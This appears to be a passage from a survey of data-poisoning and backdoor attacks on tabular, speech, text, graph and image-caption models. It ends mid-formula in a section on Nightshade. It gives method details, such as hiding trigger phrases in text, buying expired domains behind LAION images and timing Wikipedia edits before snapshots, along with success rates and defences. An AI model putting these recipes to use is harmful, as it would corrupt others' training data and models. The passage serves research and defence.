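Against the basic version of Tabdoor, the spectral signatures defence separated most poisoned rows from clean ones by their internal representations in TabNet, except with the in-range trigger on the particle data. It mostly failed when Pleiter and colleagues set the trigger to the most common values within the target class instead of those in the whole table. It also missed CatBack in more than 75% of cases, even though the defender knew the poisoning rate.

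Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean data barely activate, then briefly retrains the network. Against a one-column trigger in FT-Transformer, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% but also lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%. Against CatBack on the census data, the success rate fell to 25% for FT-Transformer but only to 84% for SAINT.

Searching for the trigger is harder on tables than on images. Neural Cleanse assumes that no small change to the inputs can make a clean model put most of them in one class, but a high elevation alone can make a clean model predict a particular type of forest. When Pleiter and colleagues tried every value in every column, they could not reliably distinguish influential columns like elevation from a real trigger. The search worked better when the trigger was in an unimportant column.

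Tajalli and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse never detected CatBack, but it could not have done so on four of their five datasets, which have only two classes. The method measures how far the patch size for one class lies from the median, relative to the typical distance. With two classes, both are equally far from the median, so the score is about 0.67 whether or not there is a backdoor, which is below the alarm threshold of 2. Their results for Beatrix, a defence that compares correlations between internal features, have the same problem, because its usual score of −0.39 is the logarithm of 0.67. Only the forest data, with seven classes, provided a test of the two defences, and there both missed the backdoor in all three networks.

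### Poison in the context

Developers train a tabular foundation model in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. The user then supplies labelled rows, called the context, together with the row to classify, and the model classifies it without further training. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, put a backdoor in this context. They used the models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL and two datasets of network traffic. Each poisoned row was labelled "benign" and had selected columns set to ten standard deviations above the average.

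Ten poisoned rows among 2,000 made the models classify 96–100% of triggered malicious traffic as benign. Accuracy on clean traffic stayed above 99% even with far more poison. But an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context had no systematic effect, even when choosing 20% of them. That test covered only one strategy, which favoured rows close to the other class, on data that all the models classified easily. The backdoor's trigger was extreme enough that a simple range check could find it.

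Nassiri and colleagues report a success rate of zero against XGBoost, but they trained it only on clean rows, so the result confirms that the attack works through the context and does not show that XGBoost is safer. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) makes the fairer comparison by training ordinary models on the same poisoned rows. In its targeted attack, the attacker replaces a context row with an exact copy of the row to be misclassified, but with the wrong label.

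Across 30 datasets, one mislabeled copy of the target row reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. The same copies with correct labels reversed almost none, and performance on other rows hardly changed. Among the trained models, one mislabeled copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (also based on decision trees), and 1.8% for logistic regression. Foundation models are therefore not unusually vulnerable to this attack.

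The copy works because these models compare the new row with the labelled ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier TabPFN behaves much like a weighted vote among context rows. In Alparslan's successful attacks on TabPFN, a single copy received only 31% of the vote on average, but it also raised the vote share of genuine rows with the wrong label to 45%, about four times their share without the attack. Poison aimed at general accuracy had much less effect. When Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the most central context rows, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

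**Does this still count as poisoning?** If poisoning means altering training data, then strictly speaking it does not. The model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, and its answer for a row $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = F(x;\, \theta,\, \mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{C}_p),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the clean context and $\mathcal{C}_p$ the attacker's rows. In this respect the attack is closer to evasion. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line, since it defines training data as data used to fit parameters. Yet the context does the job of a training set, and Alparslan classes his attack as targeted poisoning under NIST's taxonomy.

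The attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities still describe the attack well, but the threat model also has to state when the data take effect. If the operator fixes the context once and reuses it, the attacker must act beforehand, as with ordinary training data. If the model reads a live table, someone who records past cases could submit an application, add a copy of it with the desired outcome, and delete the copy after the decision. The two-level problem also reduces to one level, because the attacker has no training to predict.

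Alparslan proposes restricting who can write to the table, logging the context behind each prediction, and looking for duplicates of the new row. The duplicate check found every poisoned copy but also flagged 2% of ordinary rows. It would miss a slightly altered copy, and he did not test how well such copies work.

### The six questions for tabular data

1. **Who can insert data?** For Tabdoor and CatBack, a company that does the training or someone who controls part of the data source. With a live context, anyone who can write to the table.

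2. **How much?** Tabdoor needed as few as 37 rows in one test, but up to 3% of the data with common values. CatBack mostly succeeded with 1–2%. In a context of 2,000 rows, ten were enough for a backdoor, and one to three copies usually reversed a single prediction.

3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** Usually yes. Tabdoor's clean-label variant also worked in most tests, but it still inserted an out-of-range value.

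4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** Tabdoor assumes the training data but not the model. CatBack can also work without knowing the victim's model, and often with a tenth of the data. The copying attack requires only the values of the target row.

5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** There is no agreed measure. At a minimum, each value must be valid for its column, and a careful reviewer would also expect the combination to make sense.

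6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** A backdoor requires changes to the row, for instance through false statements in an application. The copying attack leaves the target row as it is, but the attacker has to know it before the prediction and get the copy into the context in time.

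## Speech, text classification and graphs

The attacks described so far come from different teams, so it is often unclear whether success rates differ because of the type of data or because of how each team ran its tests. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, reduced this problem by running similar backdoor attacks on images, text, sound and graphs. They varied the trigger's size and position and the poisoning rate.

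### Similar backdoors in four kinds of data

The attacker adds poisoned examples to the training set without knowing the victim's architecture or training algorithm. In the simple attack, these examples have false labels, as in BadNets. The clean-label attack keeps the correct labels but omits the step that Turner and colleagues added to make the examples harder to classify. The graph tests used only the false-label attack.

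| Data | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success with false labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST) | Square of random pixels, 4 to 12 pixels wide | 0.05–1.7% | 100% with 300 or more images | Low on Fashion-MNIST, much higher on CIFAR-10 |
| Text (film reviews, news articles) | One to four fixed words | 0.25–1% | At most 80% on the simpler of two networks | Low on news, higher on reviews |
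| Sound (one-word recordings) | 7 kHz tone lasting 20–80 milliseconds | 0.4–1.5% | Nearly 100% with 100 or more recordings on one of two networks | Very low |
| Graphs (molecules, synthetic graphs, citations) | Small subgraph, or a few changed node features | 15–20% | 86–99.9% for whole graphs, 72–92% for single nodes | Not tested |

The only pattern that held in all four was that more poisoned data generally made the attack more successful. The sound tests also suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters separately from the poisoning rate. A network that processes each recording in order was easier to poison when it learned 30 words than when it learned 10. The poisoning rates were the same, but the larger dataset contained almost three times as many poisoned recordings. Koffas and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, although they did not test it directly.

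Larger triggers made attacks on images, text and sound more successful. On the molecules, the success rate peaked with a trigger of five nodes, and when the attacker changed the features of single nodes, the number of changed features made no clear difference. The best position for a trigger depended on both the network and the data. In the sound tests, a tone at the end of the recording worked best on one network, but position made no difference on the other. In the film reviews, the end was the best position for a network with pretrained word representations and the worst for the simpler network. A trigger in a graph has no position because the nodes have no order.

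Clean-label attacks were weak on all three types of data tested, but how weak depended on the dataset. Most words in a news article indicate its topic, so a network gains little from relying on the trigger. In a long film review, only a few words express an opinion, so the trigger is more useful.

Accuracy on clean data changed by less than one percentage point for images, text and sound, but fell by up to 5.3 points for graphs. This doesn't show that graphs are more fragile, because the graph attacks poisoned 15–20% of the data and the others at most 1.7%. The largest image trigger covered 18% of a Fashion-MNIST picture, so the study is better evidence of how networks learn triggers than of what an attacker could hide. Koffas and colleagues describe their findings as indications.

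They also chose tasks that resemble image classification, with one label for each recording or text. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) makes the same simplification, even though most speech recognition has to produce a sequence of words. But its attacker, who uploads recordings to a crowdsourced dataset, is realistic.

### Speech: a sequence of labels

In *VenoMave*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a hybrid speech recogniser, the type they say Amazon's Alexa used. The recogniser divides a recording into short, overlapping frames. A neural network assigns each frame to a state, which is part of a word, and a decoder then finds the most probable word sequence for these states.

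An attacker needs only one wrong output to make an image classifier label a fish as a dog, but must change a whole sequence of states in the right order to have a spoken "eight" recognised as "nine". Suppose the word lasts six frames and the attack works on each frame 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then works on all six only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time. The real odds are harder to calculate, because several sequences of states count as "nine" and the decoder may tolerate a wrong frame.

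The training procedure creates two more obstacles. Speech recognisers usually train from scratch, so the attacker has no fixed feature extractor to study. The transcript also contains only the words in a recording, not the state each frame belongs to. The victim's system assigns frames to states during training and revises the assignments as the network improves, so neither the attacker nor a human labeller chooses the frame labels.

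The attack starts by choosing a sequence of states for the target word, based on how often each state occurs when people say that word in the training data. It then treats each frame of the target recording as a separate targeted attack. For a frame whose true state is $Y$, the number of poisoned frames is

$$P_Y = \text{freq}(Y) \cdot r_p,$$

where $\text{freq}(Y)$ is how often the state occurs in the training data and $r_p$ is the poison budget. With a budget of 0.005, a state that occurs 10,000 times requires 50 poisoned frames. Common states need more poison because more clean frames compete with it.

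The attacker takes these frames from recordings that already contain the desired state and alters the sound until the average of the frames' internal representations matches that of the target frame. This is the objective of Bullseye Polytope, which Aghakhani also helped develop. To handle training from scratch, the attacker trains eight new surrogates on the current poisoned data in every round.

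Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attack on TIDIGITS, a dataset of spoken digit sequences with 8,623 training recordings. They chose 30 recordings of single digits at random and tried to change each into another digit. The attack succeeded in 26 of the 30 cases (86.67%), with an average of 25 seconds of poisoned sound in about four hours of training data. That is 0.17% of the data by duration, but it was spread over about 388 recordings (4.5% of the files), so an outsider who contributes recordings would need access to that many. Accuracy on other recordings fell by about one percentage point.

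The attacker needed to know little about the victim. When the victim used other small networks and training settings, the success rate stayed at 80–87%. It was 86.67% when the attacker's and victim's recordings, apart from the poisons, came from entirely different speakers. On Speech Commands, a larger set of one-word recordings, the paper reports a success rate of 80%, but it lists four of the 15 attacks as failures, which gives 73%.

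**Over the air.** A microphone also records the room's echoes, so the target may not sound as it did when the attacker made the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues simulated three rooms with different amounts of echo and found success rates of 33% to 73%, even though the attacker had not prepared for any room. They did not play the recordings through a real loudspeaker. Still, the poisons were more robust to this change than feature collision was to a mirrored image in the 2021 benchmark.

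For sound, a natural substitute for the pixel bound is a model of hearing that estimates which changes will be masked by other sounds. But the attack depended on audible changes. When the noise was limited to 30 decibels above the hearing threshold, the success rate fell from 87% to 43%, and at 20 decibels the attack never worked.

Aghakhani and colleagues therefore also asked 23 people to transcribe poisoned recordings from successful attacks. The listeners wrote the original words for 87% of the recordings, so most of the poisons had correct labels. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that the other 13% did not clearly meet the definition of clean-label. The test measured only whether people understood the words, and a reviewer could understand a recording but still find it suspiciously noisy.

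Newer recognisers such as Whisper produce text directly. *GhostWord* (2026) backdoored Whisper, linking each trigger to a particular wrong word. It gives its poisoning rate as the share of recordings altered, and notes that this overstates the change because only a small part of each transcript differs. VenoMave's 0.17% has the opposite problem because it counts only the altered sound, not the rest of each file. Poisoning rates for sequences are therefore comparable only when papers count the same unit. Two defences reduced the success of GhostWord's attack but also increased the recogniser's errors on clean speech.

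Speech attacks could keep the gradients and surrogate models used in image attacks because sound, like brightness, is nearly continuous. VenoMave dropped the fixed feature extractor and replaced the single wrong label with a sequence of states. It only partly replaced the pixel bound, because using a model of human hearing weakened the attack considerably and the listening test checked the label rather than the sound quality.

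### Text classification: replacing whole words

As with categories in a table, an attacker can't change a word slightly. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient shows which way to move the embedding, but usually no token has the resulting values.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used the gradient to choose among existing tokens instead. The attacker simulates one training step on the poisoned text and calculates how the embedding $e_i$ at position $i$ affects the attacker's loss afterwards. The best replacement is approximately

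$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \; e'^{\top} \, \nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{t+1}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ holds the embeddings of all the tokens and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the parameters after the simulated step. If the gradient is (1, −2), for example, tokens with the embeddings (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) score 2, −1 and −2, so the last one looks best. Because a new token can be a long way from the old one, this estimate is rough. The attacker therefore tries the 50 best candidates at each position and keeps the one that actually gives the lowest loss. To avoid depending on one set of parameters, Wallace and colleagues averaged over several clean models from different stages of training.

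**Hiding the trigger phrase.** The attacker wants a film-review classifier to label every sentence that mentions a particular film as positive. Adding negative sentences about "James Bond: No Time to Die" with the label "positive" could achieve this, but a defender could find them by searching for the title. Wallace and colleagues started from such sentences and replaced tokens until nothing of the title remained. One result was "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time".

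With 50 of these hidden poisons, the classifier judged 49% of the negative test sentences about the film as positive. Fifty poisons that contained the title had a success rate of 100%, so hiding the title reduced the success rate by about half. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The training set contained 67,439 examples, so the poisoning rate was less than 0.1%, but most of those examples are fragments of longer sentences. Without the fragments, there are only 6,970 examples, and the poisoning rate is 0.7%.

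Wallace and colleagues also attacked a German–English translation model, a harder target because each source phrase corresponds closely to a particular translation. With up to 150 poisons, the model translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time. They relaxed the rules for this test, allowing "coffee" in the poisons but not "iced" or "hot".

Ordinary users supply the trigger whenever they write about the film, so the attacker needs no access at test time. Accidental activation, which was a risk for the insider with sunglasses, is the purpose of this attack.

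The hidden poisons are often poor English, and a person would probably notice the example above. Automatic filtering was less successful. Wallace and colleagues used a language model to calculate each training sentence's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its words are, and inspected the sentences with the highest values. After 622 sentences, or 9% of the data, they had found 18 of the 50 poisons. This was better than the four or five that random inspection would have found, but genuine film reviews contain many odd sentences too. A search by distance in embedding space found 42 poisons after 1,555 sentences, but the defender must already know the trigger phrase to use it.

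The hidden poisons also have false labels, since most of them still sound negative. Wallace and colleagues argue that labels often come from users, for example when people mark emails as spam. The attack would be much easier to detect if someone checked the labels.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, kept the labels correct. Despite the title, theirs is a targeted attack on one chosen sentence, and it adapts feature collision to words. The attacker takes a sentence $x$ that already belongs to the desired class and looks for a version $x'$ that solves

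$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert f(x') - f(t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Sim}(x', x) \ge \delta, \quad \text{PPL}(x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $t$ is the target sentence and $f$ gives a sentence's internal representation. The two limits replace the pixel bound. The similarity $\text{Sim}$ must not be too low, and the perplexity $\text{PPL}$ must not be too high.

A sentence with ten possible replacements for each of 19 words has $10^{19}$ versions, so Gan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which combines the best candidates from one round to make those of the next. The limits preserve the label better than the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, someone who was excited about watching tennis becomes "thrilled" about football, so the sentence is still positive but describes a different event.

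Text attacks kept the bilevel formulation and surrogate models of image attacks, but could not use small continuous changes. What counts as "unnoticeable" in text depends on what the attacker wants to hide. Wallace and colleagues hid the trigger phrase but gave up fluency and correct labels. Gan and colleagues preserved both, but their attack targeted only one sentence at a time.

### Graphs: examples that affect one another

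A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as scientific papers and their citations. A graph neural network usually classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. At layer $l$, node $i$ gets the representation

$$h_i^{l} = f^{l}\bigl(h_i^{l-1}, \, \text{AGG}(\{h_j^{l-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\})\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours and AGG combines their representations, for instance by averaging them. After two layers, a node's representation also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

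When each layer of a graph model averages a node's value with those of its neighbours, links both spread poison and dilute it. Suppose every node has three neighbours and starts with the value 0, and an attacker changes one node's value to 4. After one layer, the poisoned node's value falls to 1, and each of its neighbours rises to 1 even though the attacker never changed them directly.

Graph classification is less like image classification when the examples are nodes in one graph. In one test by Koffas and colleagues, the examples were papers in a citation network, and the unlabelled test papers were already in the graph during training. In another, each example was a separate molecule. Poison in one molecule can't spread through links to another, so this task is closer to image classification.

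**Subgraph triggers.** To put a backdoor into a classifier of whole graphs, the attacker inserts a small group of nodes, linked in a particular pattern, into some of the training graphs and changes those graphs' labels. This subgraph serves the same purpose as the patch on an image. The attacker can use the same subgraph everywhere or adapt its links and node features to each graph. In the four-domain study, the fixed subgraph succeeded 96–98% of the time on the molecules and 86–88% on a set of synthetic graphs. The adaptive one succeeded at least 98% of the time on both. But the molecules had fewer than 16 nodes on average, so a five-node trigger was about a third the size of a typical molecule. The altered graph may well not represent a chemically plausible molecule, just as a program may not work after an arbitrary change to its features.

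On a social platform, an attacker can easily edit a profile but may be unable to change other users' links. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) adds that attackers of graphs whose nodes carry text can't directly edit the numerical features that earlier attacks relied on, and that optimising links alone works much less well. Its attack changes both a node's text and the node's connections to trigger nodes.

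Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the text of a graph's nodes without changing any links. The attacker knows the training graph but not the victim's network. A surrogate model first identifies the nodes whose class is most uncertain, since these are easier to redirect. A generator then writes trigger text for each of these nodes, based on a representation that includes the node's neighbours. The attacker either replaces the original text with the trigger or appends the trigger to it, and assigns the node the target label.

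They tested the attack on three citation networks, using 1% of the unlabelled training nodes. The table gives the success rates without a defence and with a filter that removes structural outliers:

| Dataset | Nodes | Overwriting | Overwriting, filter | Appending | Appending, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
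| ArXiv | 169,343 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 81.6% |

On Cora, the same filter reduced the success rate of an earlier attack with structural triggers from 95% to zero. It can detect little when the attacker changes no links.

In an ablation on ArXiv, when the generator used only each node's own text and ignored its neighbours, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 85.5% for overwriting and from 93.2% to 76.3% for appending. This fits the dilution in the example above, because a trigger has to remain effective after the network mixes it with the surrounding text.

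The poisoning rate understates the size of the attack, because only about a tenth of the training nodes have labels and every poisoned node receives one. On Cora, about 27 poisoned nodes make up roughly a tenth of the labelled examples. The clean model was also less accurate on Cora than the poisoned one, at 77.8% compared with 86.7%. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a classifier this much, so the two models were probably not trained under the same conditions.

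The attack also sometimes produced conspicuous text. One overwritten abstract repeats the phrase "dozens of arguments for the elimination of algorithms" seven times. Appending a sentence keeps the original abstract, but the sentence added in the paper's example is hardly coherent. Luo and colleagues measured naturalness mainly by perplexity, which can't replace a human reader because repeating a phrase makes it easier to predict and so lowers the perplexity. The attack worked on five types of graph network, but the attacker and the victim used the same model to convert text into numbers, so it is uncertain whether the attack would work against an unknown text model.

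Graph attacks keep the trigger and false labels of BadNets but replace the patch with a subgraph or a piece of text. They also replace the limit on pixel changes with a requirement that links and text look plausible. In node classification, attackers can no longer assume that changing one example leaves the others unchanged.

### The six questions for speech, text and graphs

| Question | Speech | Text classification | Graphs |
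|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can insert data?** | Contributors to crowdsourced or open collections of recordings | Anyone whose posts, reviews or feedback the victim collects | Users who can edit their own text; changing links may need more access |
| **How much?** | About 25 seconds in four hours for one target, spread over 388 recordings | 50 sentences for a hidden phrase; 50 to 1,000 texts for visible trigger words | 1% of unlabelled nodes with text triggers; 15–20% of training examples in the four-domain study |
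| **Does the attacker control the labels?** | Not in VenoMave, where transcripts stay the same and the victim's system labels the frames | Yes for the hidden phrase, no for the synonym attack | Yes in the attacks described here |
| **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** | The target recording and some similar speech, but not the victim's network | The architecture and training data in the hidden-phrase tests, but not the parameters | The training graph, but not the victim's graph network |
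| **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** | Listeners still write down the right words, even if they hear noise | No trigger phrase in the training data, or limits on similarity and perplexity | Plausible text and no unusual links, without an agreed measure |
| **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** | Not for VenoMave, but the target must sound much as it did before; a backdoor needs its trigger | Not if ordinary users write the phrase, and not for the synonym attack | Yes, to add the subgraph, features or text |

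## Image-caption models trained on web data

Clean-label attacks on images assume that the victim, or someone the victim trusts, checks the labels. There is no such check for models that learn from captioned pictures on the web. OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known of them, on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, too many for people to inspect. The person who publishes a picture usually writes its caption too, so an attacker can publish a picture with a caption that doesn't match it.

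### How a model learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder $f$ turns a picture into an embedding, and the text encoder $g$ does the same for a caption. At each step, training takes a batch of pictures $x_i$ with their captions $c_i$. It adjusts both encoders to make each picture's embedding similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of the other captions. Leaving out some details, training minimises

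$$-\sum_{i} s\bigl(f(x_i), g(c_i)\bigr) + \sum_{i \neq j} s\bigl(f(x_i), g(c_j)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. SimCLR, the contrastive method that weakened unlearnable examples, compares two versions of one picture in a similar way, without captions.

The trained model can classify pictures without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, and the model picks the one most similar to the picture. Suppose "a photo of a cat" has the embedding (1, 0), "a photo of a dog" has (0, 1), and a picture has (0.6, 0.8). The picture's similarity is 0.6 to the cat caption and 0.8 to the dog caption, so the answer is "dog". If an attacker can move the picture's embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the answer becomes "cat".

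### Three poisoned pairs in three million

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes a targeted attack in which the attacker chooses a picture and a wrong label, such as "basketball". The attacker collects captions that contain this word and adds the picture to the training data several times, each time with a different caption. The captions have to vary because training can fit a mismatched pair by moving either the picture's embedding or the caption's. With many captions, it is easier to move the one picture's embedding. If the victim deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy so that none of them match exactly.

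Carlini and Terzis trained models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. They tried to make the models classify randomly chosen images as randomly chosen members of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With three poisoned pairs, they succeeded 40% of the time. In a set of 15 million pairs, they succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs. The attack on the larger set used five times as many poisoned pairs and succeeded half as often, though Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger set was not much harder to poison.

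To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts a patch on many different pictures and gives them captions about the target class. The patch covered about 0.5% of each picture. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall significantly.

Measuring success rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours, so Carlini and Terzis studied the effect of scale with a measure that needed less compute. They calculated how similar the embeddings of two pictures become when both carry the patch. Two random pictures had a similarity of about 0.1, and two patched ones 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. With 300 poisoned pairs, this effect hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million, so the number an attacker needs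 depends somewhat on the dataset's size. Larger models were easier to poison. The backdoor never worked on a model with 1 million parameters and always worked on one with 30 million.

Carlini and Terzis contrast their rates with the 1% or so that earlier clean-label attacks needed. But their attacker writes false captions, so the attacks by Chen and colleagues on face recognition, which used false labels, are a closer match:

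| Attack | Labels or captions | Poisons / training examples | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, gradient matching on CIFAR-10 | Correct | 500 / 50,000 | 1% | 90% |
| Targeted, copies of a face photograph | False | 5 / 600,000 | 0.0008% | All ten runs |
| Targeted, image-caption model | False | 3 / 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Backdoor, Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10 | Correct | 500 / 50,000 | 1% | 85% |
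| Backdoor, purple sunglasses | False | 57 / 600,000 | 0.01% | About 90% |
| Backdoor, image-caption model | False | 300 / 3,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% |

Image-caption models don't seem to need far fewer poisoned examples than supervised classifiers attacked with false labels. The main difference is that attackers can get false labels into an image-caption model's training data much more easily.

### Misdirecting an image search

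Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, attacked image search, where a user types a description and the model returns the pictures whose embeddings are most similar to the description's. (This is not the Yang of *Jigsaw Puzzle*.) The victim fine-tunes a pretrained CLIP model on data that contains mismatched image-caption pairs. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture.

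In the first version of the attack, the attacker wants searches using descriptions of sheep to return one particular photograph of an aeroplane. In the second, the attacker wants them to return any photographs of aeroplanes, including ones that were not in the training data. The table shows the share of searches that returned a target photograph among the first ten results. The baseline is the same share for randomly chosen descriptions.

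| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Baseline | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep to one aeroplane picture (Flickr-PASCAL) | 125 | 0.08% | 3% | 97% |
| Boats to one dog picture (COCO) | 1,420 | 0.24% | 4% | 78% |
| Sheep to any aeroplane (Flickr-PASCAL) | 125 | 0.08% | 20% | 94% |
| Boats to any dog (COCO) | 1,420 | 0.24% | 12% | 52% |

A third version planted two false links at once, for example from sheep to aeroplanes and from sofas to birds. Each link worked in more than half of the searches.

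A higher poisoning rate generally made the attack stronger, but even a rate of 0.03% on Flickr-PASCAL brought the highest-ranked aeroplane to about sixth place on average, compared with 51st for random descriptions. When Yang and colleagues kept the rate at 0.24% and used only half or a quarter of COCO, the results did not vary consistently with the dataset's size. Even the smallest set may have contained more poison than the attack needed, so these results don't show that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples.

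The attack also worked across datasets. Yang and colleagues poisoned training data from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with short descriptions, and tested the model on Flickr-PASCAL. An aeroplane was among the first five results in 88% of the searches for sheep, about the same as when they poisoned Flickr-PASCAL itself (86%). An attacker may therefore only need to poison data similar to what users will later search.

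A program can easily spot a picture of an aeroplane with a caption about sheep. Yang and colleagues used a separate, clean CLIP model to remove pairs whose picture and caption had very different embeddings. When a model was trained on the remaining pairs, the first aeroplane in its search results appeared in 49th place on average, instead of second. Such a filter can partly replace the human labeller, but the defender needs a clean model to run it. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data also worked. After 50 steps, the share of searches with an aeroplane in the first ten results fell from 94% to 3%.

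*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the whole training process, like the malicious company in BadNets. The trigger is something already visible in a picture, so the attacker changes no pixels. Someone who could only post pictures could not carry out the attack as described. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) presents a defence that looks for backdoors in the finished model. Both papers study CLIP-type models, so they are weak evidence about newer commercial systems with different training and filtering.

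### Expired domains and timed edits

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get data into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) investigates how an outsider could do this. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user of the dataset has to download the pictures. Some of the domain names expire after the list is compiled. Anyone who buys one can put different pictures at the old addresses, and every later download will include them.

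About 0.7% of the pictures in LAION-400M were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset for $60 a year. They bought several domains from each of ten datasets and recorded requests without supplying any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign of such an attack on the two datasets they checked.

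The published list already contains the captions, so this attacker cannot write them. To have a picture classified as an apple, the attacker buys domains hosting images whose captions mention apples and puts the picture at those images' addresses. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by changing their own copy of LAION-400M and training one model on it. With 1,000 replaced pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified six of ten targets as intended. They used the same method to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

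The $60 estimate covers the cheapest pictures, whatever their captions, so it doesn't apply to these attacks, which need particular captions. For each of the two tests, Carlini and colleagues chose domains that cost up to $1,000 in total.

**Edits before a snapshot.** An attacker can reach other datasets without owning a website. Many text datasets, including some for pretraining language models, use copies of Wikipedia that it publishes twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever the article contained when the program saved it. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a nearly constant speed, so the attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$:

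$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

Here $t_0$ is the time when the new copy starts, and the terms in brackets are the corresponding times for the previous copy. If the program reached an article nine hours into the previous copy, the attacker edits that article just under nine hours into the new one.

A malicious edit has to be made shortly before Wikipedia is copied, because an editor may undo an earlier one and a later one misses the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits would get into the copy for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they say that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

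### What integrity checks can prevent

A dataset's maintainer can protect against changed pictures by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Users discard any picture that no longer matches its code. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and report that six, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes. They also report adding an optional check to the most popular download program. Researchers at Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with its copies of the site.

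The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three new ones had appeared without hashes even after they published their findings. They also pointed out that websites often resize or recompress pictures for harmless reasons, and that a strict check would discard all of these. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. More tolerant hashes would keep the harmlessly altered pictures, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to pass.

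Hashes also protect only against changes made after the maintainer compiled the list. If an attacker publishes a picture with a false caption before then, the poisoned picture gets a valid hash. The checks therefore block attacks that rely on buying expired domains, but not the simpler attack that Carlini and Terzis assumed.

The proposed remedies for Wikipedia are to save the articles in random order, or to delay releasing each copy so that it can include corrections by trusted editors. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from about 50% to 90%.

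### Image generators

An image generator has no class to flip, so the attacker's goal needs a new definition. For Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, it is to corrupt a concept, for example so that a request for a dog produces a cat. The attacker takes a dog photograph $x$ with a matching caption and a generated cat picture $x^a$, and looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a) \rVert^2 + \alpha \max\bigl(\lVert \delta \rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p, \, 0\bigr),$$

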